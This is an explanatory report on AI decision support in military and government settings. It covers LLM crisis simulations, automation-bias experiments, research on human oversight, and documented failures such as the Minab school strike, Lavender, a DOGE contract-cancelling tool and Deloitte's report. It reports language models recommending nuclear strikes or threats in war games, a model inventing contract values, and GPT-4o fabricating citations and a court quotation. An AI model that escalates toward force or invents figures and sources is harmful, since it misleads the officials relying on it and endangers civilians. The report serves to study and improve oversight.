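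Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a conflict between two fictional nations, varying only the language, and asked them, as a strategic adviser, to recommend the tenth move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Allies who consult the same model in their own languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

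### Are simulated crises a guide to real advice?

Payne's models played leaders in a contest that one side would win, with no real consequences for the models, whereas a staff officer normally asks for several options and may ask for the risks of each. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that a simulation's abstraction can also influence how much moral judgement enters it. A move on an abstract scale may not bring to mind the people it would kill.

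The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests something closer to an adviser's job, since the models recommended an action to a named state. But its multiple-choice questions left out options such as consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses. In arms control they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The benchmark also has no human answers, so it can't show whether experts would be more consistent or less inclined to threaten nuclear force.

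Claude's results illustrate how much the set-up matters. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The newer version may be more restrained, but a game with many turns also offers more chances to escalate than a single question. Language models don't always favour force, either. They refused to make concessions in Payne's games, but Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its benchmark responses.

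The simulations can't predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, and each new version makes the old percentages less useful. They can still show which problems to look for. The same model can give different advice on a second attempt, and developers' safety training hasn't removed that inconsistency. All eight models in the benchmark avoided nuclear use in at least 98% of escalation responses, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of those responses, depending on the model. Staff who relied on such a model to list their options could see nuclear threats more often than they expected, and might come to see them as routine.

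A model may also behave differently once an agency adds its own instructions, documents and software. Jensen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the whole system as users will receive it. Their results also show that one kind of question isn't enough to judge a model, because Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most.

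### When should a commander rely on such a tool?

CSET advises looking at the tool's scope, its data, and how people will use it. A weapon-matching tool with a defined list of weapons and current weather data has a clear scope, and staff can check its data. A general chatbot answers any question about the enemy, so its scope is not clear, and there may be hardly any data on how that enemy behaves in war. CSET notes that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable in such cases because analysts can understand the context better.

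Commanders should decide in advance when, where and for what purpose their staff may use a tool, and revise those decisions as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. For the radar strike, a commander might let software propose flight schedules at any time, but allow automatic weapon matching only while the weather feed is working. She might treat a language model's suggestions about how the enemy would react as questions for her intelligence staff to investigate, and not let them affect the ranking of plans.

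CSET also recommends that operators be trained thoroughly, that those involved in lethal operations pass formal examinations, and that units using these systems be certified regularly. Each unit should have a responsible AI officer who reports incidents and records both software faults and users' mistakes, much as the services already do for accidents. Plans that staff reject are also worth recording, because they can reveal faults to developers. In Las Vegas, developers learned about faults by sitting beside the battle managers, but on a classified network they may not learn that a plan proposed a weapon that can't see through cloud unless somebody records it.

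## Does human review catch the errors?

People who review AI output catch some of its mistakes, miss others, and occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. In experiments, review has helped most when the reviewer was better at the task than the software. When the software was better, the final decisions were on average worse than the software's own.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose planning software recommends an infrared-guided weapon for a target under heavy cloud, as happened in the Air Force's experiments, and an officer has to approve the plan. She needs time to read it properly, and she has to know that cloud can block an infrared sensor. She also needs a weather report from another source, because if the software has assumed clear skies, its display will show nothing wrong. She needs the authority to reject the plan, and a commander who won't penalize her for delaying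 the mission.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use a list by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four requirements. She must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the risk, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. An officer reviewing a bad plan, for instance, needs both the weather report that would reveal the problem and the authority to stop the plan.

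Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge requirement into three parts. The relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. This helps an agency work out why a review failed. If the reviewer missed the cloud report because it was on a third screen, more training in how infrared sensors work won't help.

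Productivity targets can also reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and adding a second reviewer doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

"Human review" can mean approving each output, supervising a system and being able to stop it, or auditing its results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A human "in the loop" approves every decision, one "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

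Approval and supervision differ most when the reviewer is busy. If she must approve every ammunition order, any she overlooks stay in the queue and a battalion may run short. If the software sends orders unless she stops them, any she overlooks go out, whether right or wrong. Supervision also requires watching for long periods, which people do poorly. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many AI agents interact.

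An audit comes too late to stop a particular air strike or restore a benefit payment on the day a family needed it, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows. For example, a month of mislabelled lorries may show that a detector fails in snow. Gaube and colleagues therefore want the people who check individual outputs to report problems to developers, who can retrain the system, and to compliance staff, who can demand changes.

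### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task, with 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

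In most rounds, participants answered, received advice and could then change their answers. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They had a 25% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds were less likely to switch, and everyone switched more in the harder rounds. These figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on AI, not how often it led people into error.

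*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjustment for differences such as sex, practice scores and AI background.

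That is a large difference. Kahn and colleagues describe the study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They were also students, so experienced officers might do better or worse.

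The experiment doesn't show that officers will catch 92% of AI errors. It counted automation bias only when a cadet switched answers, so it didn't count cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft when the AI agreed with them. The cadets could also see the picture, unlike an officer who sees only a symbol on a map. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the AI gives no alert, as when a detector misses a launcher.

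Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But these totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. They are therefore a poor measure of how often people distrust good advice.

### When people and AI do better together

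Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different kinds of task, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of people using AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

People using AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it. But people using AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23.

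The improvement over people alone could come entirely from people accepting good advice, so it doesn't prove that anyone caught an error. Measuring what the reviewer adds requires comparing the final decisions with those the AI would have made by itself. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), so people must have done more harm by rejecting its right answers than good by correcting its wrong ones. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

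One of the experiments shows both results with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would misjudge 270, while people using it would misjudge 310. Out of 1,000 birds, the AI alone would also misjudge 270, but people using it would misjudge only 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

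By this reasoning, human review should have helped with the Maven detections, because analysts were more accurate than the software in the figures published in 2024. Review would be less likely to help with the Air Force's DASH-3 problems, where the best tool did far better than the staff. Neither comparison tested review itself, so this is only a reason to run such a test.

Average accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. A reviewer who rejects ten sound plans and stops one strike on a hospital lowers the accuracy score, but most people would still want her reviewing the plans.

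The pattern has persisted with generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The performance measures include speed as well as accuracy. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict how well review will work in a particular office.

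### Ten missed errors a day

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Of the 20 wrong recommendations, 10 get through. In general, the number of errors that pass is

N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

If five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking 1,000 recommendations between them, they have 1.8 minutes for each one. If the volume doubles, they have 54 seconds. Twice as many errors would get through even if the reviewers still caught the same share, and with half the time they will probably catch a smaller share.

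| Recommendations a day | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 50% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 25% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 25% | 15 |

In the third row, doubling the volume triples the number of missed errors. In the last row, the AI is twice as accurate, but more errors get through than in the first row. The catch rates are invented, but there is some evidence that better software makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

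Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 980 correct ones in the first row, they lose 49 good recommendations to stop 10 bad ones. That trade-off may be acceptable when the recommendations are bombing targets, but not when they are urgent deliveries of blood.

A second reviewer helps only if her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If she caught half of the 10 errors the first one missed, five would remain. But if all 10 came from outdated entries whose dates neither reviewer could see, she would approve them too.

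Pressure for speed can also leave little time for review. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote on X that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, he added that AI could shorten processes from hours or even days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but if the whole process must finish in seconds, the person deciding can do little more than accept or reject the AI's output.

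### Can oversight rules make a bad algorithm look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

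He starts from evidence that people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. If so, adding a reviewer won't make an unreliable algorithm safe. But it makes the algorithm easier to defend, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision. The agency then faces less pressure to show that the algorithm is good enough to use, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer may be blamed.

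Green gives examples of this reasoning. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County said that its child welfare screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

The evidence on working officials is mixed. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled risk scores that favoured release, which increased detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, however, an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of the tool's errors. That result counts against the strongest version of Green's claim, but he is right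 that an agency can't assume its own staff will do as well.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar criticism of the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. They sensibly advise asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect. They offer no new data, and they go too far in inferring from the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that better models may lead to worse outcomes. In that analysis, when the AI was better than people, people using it still did much better than people working alone (g = 0.74), though not as well as if they had followed the AI every time.

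Defenders of human review reply that it can work if organisations design it properly and test it. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and can create an illusion of control. They say it needs assigned people with training, suitable displays and the power to intervene, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps such as an unclear division of work between the two overseers in the hiring case. But they didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors afterwards.

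NATO's research organisation reached a similar view in a January 2026 study of meaningful human control in military AI. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the study treats control as dependent on the whole system of people, technology and organisations, and as needing attention throughout a system's life. It describes 17 possible approaches, including technical design, training and better awareness of the situation, but the GovConExec summary reports no evidence on which of them reduce errors.

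These replies are closer to Green's position than they may seem. Green would let agencies use algorithms with human review if they first justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned review works, and then get public approval. The replies and Green disagree mostly about what an agency may do before it has that evidence. Green would make it wait, which seems right for a tool that ranks families for investigation. That requirement is harder to apply to a classified targeting system, because the public can't review the evidence and someone with a clearance would have to do it for them.

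### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have studied explanations more than most other remedies, with mixed results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers, but the explanations may have persuaded people to accept more good advice without helping them spot bad advice. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs get people to check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

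Giving people and software separate parts of a task looks more promising. In air planning, for example, software could calculate fuel and timing while an officer judged whether the strike might widen the war. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing work this way was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. But the finding is exploratory, and other differences between the experiments may explain it. In the 2024 analysis, only three of the experiments had fixed the division of work in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

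An agency could also have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer. She can then compare the two, and her supervisor can see how often she changes her mind. Every participant in both aircraft experiments had to do this, so the results can't show whether it reduces errors. Some participants still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Judging first also means doing the work twice, so an agency might reserve it for the most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

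If each fact were shown with its source and date, reviewers could question outdated intelligence, such as the intelligence reportedly used for the Minab strike. This argument rests mainly on logic, and reviewers may still ignore the date, so an agency should test whether displaying it changes decisions.

People respond to labels, even uninformative ones. The West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, although its advice was right or wrong at random. A "validated" label could therefore make review worse if the system was validated in a different climate or on different targets.

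The arithmetic above is a reason to limit how many outputs each reviewer checks, but the right limit depends on the task. Faas and colleagues gave twelve people in small workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas and didn't compare error rates at different workloads.

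Concentrating on doubtful cases makes good use of reviewers' limited time if the software identifies those cases reliably. An overconfident tool, like the Air Force's experimental targeting tool, would lead reviewers to overlook errors that it had given high confidence scores. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of all outputs, including those with high scores.

An agency could directly measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Managers put known mistakes into the queue, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 50 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch 10 out of 20, the range is roughly 30% to 70%, so a small office may need to collect results for several months.

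Planted errors might also keep people alert, since Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people become less careful with software that is nearly always right, though that evidence is indirect. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a reviewer who can spot a crude fake may still miss an outdated address. In a live targeting system, a planted target that nobody removed could get people killed, so such tests belong in a separate copy of the system.

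### What happens to the reviewer's own skill?

People who only check a machine's work may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. Green cites 1983 research arguing that automating part of a task can erode people's skills and make the parts left to them harder. An imagery analyst who spends two years confirming or rejecting the boxes that Maven draws may become very good at judging boxes but worse at noticing a launcher without one. Recruits who start with the software may never learn to search an image without it.

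The experiments on people and AI provide little evidence of how quickly this happens. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates don't cover longer-term effects such as skill retention. The risk still seems serious, because reviewers added most when they were better than the software. If staff get worse while the software improves, an office could move from the situation in the bird experiment to the one in the hotel experiment without changing its procedures.

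The decline could be hard to notice unless someone counted the missed errors. In the example with 1,000 recommendations a day, a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40% would let through two more errors a day. Reviewers might look more efficient, because they would approve recommendations faster and raise fewer objections.

An agency can guard against skill loss by having its staff regularly do some of the work without AI and scoring their results against known answers. This takes time from other work, but it also prepares staff for network outages. To measure how much skill they have lost, the agency needs a record of their performance before it adopted AI.

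## What have documented failures shown?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. US analysts had reviewed the site several times over the years, but nobody had corrected a database entry that described it as a military facility. Staff then loaded that entry into Maven Smart System with other potential targets. This is probably the most serious documented failure involving an AI decision support system in the US government, although the evidence so far points to old data and missed checks rather than faulty software.

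The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Other outlets repeated their accounts, so a dozen articles may be based on the same few conversations. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on officials directly involved in the investigation.

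Sources differ even on the death toll. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Its earlier article, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) also gives a figure of 168, but includes teachers and school staff in it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died.

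### How the record stayed wrong

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the school also had a website or other online presence for years. The Guard Corps was still using other buildings on the block, so there was a real military target next to the school.

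In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Some later accounts overstate what is known about those remarks. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to "a note saying one was a school", but the officials described remarks about changes at the site. The analyst may have written "school", or only that somebody had built a wall and painted the yard. A note about the wall and the paint would have helped only if someone had followed it up.

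Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years without updating the database, and the officials haven't explained why. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, according to The Decoder's summary, so other analysts' observations could be lost in the same way.

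### The rush before the war

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said this demand left less time to finalise targets. Preparing target lists took staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

No public account gives how long anyone spent checking the entry for the Minab school, and these figures don't show it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes, and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war began.

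According to CNN's sources, commanders also had warnings that the information was old. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts to re-verify outdated entries, and that senior officers set them aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight. But they left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified, even though a building's use can change.

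Bloomberg's sources described a different problem. They said some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the account is right, this was a case of automation bias.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because in one the staff were waiting for a warning and in the other commanders dismissed warnings they had. Both could be true of different people or different software. Aydogan doesn't name the platform that contained the alerts, so it's unclear whether they appeared in Maven. The difference matters for preventing another such strike, because better software might have helped staff who saw no warning, but commanders who ignored one warning might well have ignored another.

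### Did Maven malfunction?

Nobody has reported evidence that Maven independently decided to attack the school in Iran, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also finds none. According to Just Security, officials said early in the investigation that an error by an AI targeting system was unlikely. Maven appears to have presented the database entry unchanged. Human planners apparently made a similar mistake in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

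Maven may still have contributed to what happened, though the public evidence doesn't show how much. By assembling a target list in minutes, it made it practical to propose targets much faster than staff could verify them. Its map can also make an old entry look as well supported as a new one.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts provide, which may be why Central Command staff expected a check that Palantir had never promised.

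After the strike, Palantir added such a check. According to a person familiar with the matter, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the check had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how well it works without knowing how many anomalies it missed or how many sound targets it flagged. The check could also strengthen the expectation that misled staff, unless the military tells them which errors it can't find.

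### Fewer people to ask about civilians

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation units, whose staff map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut the headcount across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

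No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. The team's review wasn't mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

The cuts could make reviews much slower. Assuming a specialist needs 30 minutes to examine the surroundings of one target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working full time could finish in a little over a week, while one would need more than twelve weeks. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist who looked at a recent image would have had a good chance of seeing the playground, but one who relied on the database would have found the site listed as a naval facility.

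### The check that would have caught it

Just Security places the likely failure in target development, when staff must confirm that an object is currently a lawful target. Military lawyers also take part in targeting, but a legal review based on the same outdated entry would not have exposed the mistake.

The missing check was a simple comparison of the entry with a recent satellite image before the site went onto the strike list. At 15 minutes per target, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. That is a lot of work on the eve of a war, but feasible for the US military. Software could reduce it by comparing target coordinates with public maps and sending any site marked as a school or hospital to an analyst. Some targeting experts favour such a comparison, according to The Decoder.

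The military already had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting. A stricter design would keep any target with an expired verification date off the list until an analyst verified the target again. Commanders in a hurry could then drop the target or wait, but they couldn't dismiss the alert.

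### An unpublished investigation

A preliminary review had found by early March that US forces were probably responsible for the strike. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, called it a "targeting error" that month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to conduct the full investigation. The general submitted a report in April, but Central Command has kept it under review since.

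As of early July, according to Cohen, the military had not ordered the further assessment that the Defense Intelligence Agency normally makes after a notable strike. For that assessment, analysts study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources thought it could have been done during the investigation. A US official disagreed, saying the investigation was meant to replace the assessment and the delay since April reflected failures going back years.

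In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and that it had made no final decision on timing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. The report does not appear to have been released in the weeks after the elections.

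The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

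The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official said the United States does not target civilians, which doesn't address the finding about verification. President Trump initially blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Publishing the general's report would help test that doubt, because it could show which alerts appeared, who saw them and what the analyst wrote in 2019.

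In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern, because the people who approved it relied on a record that nobody had checked in time.

### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The reports about Israel's systems in Gaza concern a different stage, in which software allegedly produced the names and the human check took seconds. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000.

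Abraham's sources said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly making sure the target was a man. One person would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 names at that speed, and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. That is not an estimate of how many people Israel attacked by mistake, because nobody has published how many of the people on the list it attacked. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources called the boundary vague, and a police officer or a relative with some contact with Hamas might be counted either way.

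The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target against international law and the military's own directives.

The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines sources and ranks the results could fit both descriptions. But the two sides also disagree about what analysts did, and logs could settle that by showing how long reviewers kept each file open, which intelligence they read and how many names they rejected. If the officers' account is accurate, the review of each name failed, and having a second analyst read the underlying intelligence would have caught errors. If the military's account is accurate, a second analyst was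 already doing so.

The Israeli military has been more open about Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system could produce 100 in a day. The military said that Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. A high rate of agreement could mean that the software is accurate or that analysts defer to it. To tell which, the military would need to record the analyst's judgement before showing her the recommendation. Kochavi's figures measure only Gospel's speed, and no error rate for the system appears to be public.

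### Cancelling contracts for veterans

The evidence is much better for a civilian case, because reporters obtained the software's code and output. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had used at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the team, had written a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning expendable.

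The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. Government contracts often open with standard clauses, so the description of the work could come after the cut-off. The model also invented contract values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Officials could have had reasons unrelated to the tool for any of these cancellations, and the department defended its contract reviews. Lavingia acknowledged that the code made mistakes and said he would never recommend simply following its output.

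The failure began with the input, which left out most of the document. A model can't assess a service that its input doesn't describe, and its confident label didn't show the official that text was missing. Lavingia's team could have found this fault in an afternoon by running the program on 50 contracts that experienced staff already understood. The invented values were even easier to catch, because the government records what its contracts are worth. A program could have looked up each value directly, without a language model.

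A person who reviewed only the final list would have had a harder job, because she would have seen a contract title, a wrong price and a persuasive reason to cancel. It would have been better to ask the staff who used the service what would stop working without it, provided they had time to answer.

### Deloitte's invented references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false citations, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in August.

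The corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in preparing the report. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

That may be true, because an author can attach a false reference to a sound conclusion. But an official who reads such a report can't easily tell whether a conclusion came from evidence or whether somebody added the sources later to support it. Rudge recognised the errors because he knew the field, but a civil servant without that knowledge would have seen normal-looking citations to real scholars.

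Deloitte delivered the report without adequately checking its sources, and the department accepted it without catching the errors. The original report had about 140 references. At five minutes each, one person could have searched for all of them in about 12 hours, and searching for the titles alone would have exposed the nonexistent works. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer because someone has to read it. The department could also have required Deloitte to disclose any use of AI when it delivered the first version, so that officials would know to look for this kind of error.

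### What these cases can't show about frequency

The strike on one school doesn't establish the error rate across the more than 1,000 targets, because nobody has published an audit of the others. The UN mission also condemned the strike on Lamerd. In October, more than 70 members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about what they called a continued pattern of civilian casualties in Iran. It is not known how many of those strikes involved errors or how many involved AI.

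The number of failures that become public depends on how many occur and how likely each is to come out:

known failures = N × e × d,

where N is the number of decisions, e is the share that go wrong, and d is the share of wrong decisions that the public learns about. Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 decisions with AI and each has two known failures. One could have made four errors, half of which came out. The other could have made 200, of which 1% came out. Their public records would look the same.

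The failures above were unusually likely to be discovered. A destroyed school leaves physical evidence and grieving families, a published report can attract a reader who knows the subject, and ProPublica had the contract tool's code. If a secret summary leaves out an important warning, the omission may never be discovered.

News coverage can also make AI look worse than it is. Reporters have more reason to cover a consultant's false reference when a language model invented it than when an employee miscopied it. These cases leave out the errors that AI prevented, such as an anomaly that Maven's new check may have found before a strike.

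An agency could estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had complained about. The Pentagon could randomly select 300 of the first day's targets in Iran and compare each database entry with the imagery available at the time. Even if it found no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or about ten wrong entries among 1,000 targets.

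## How can such a system be tested before and during use?

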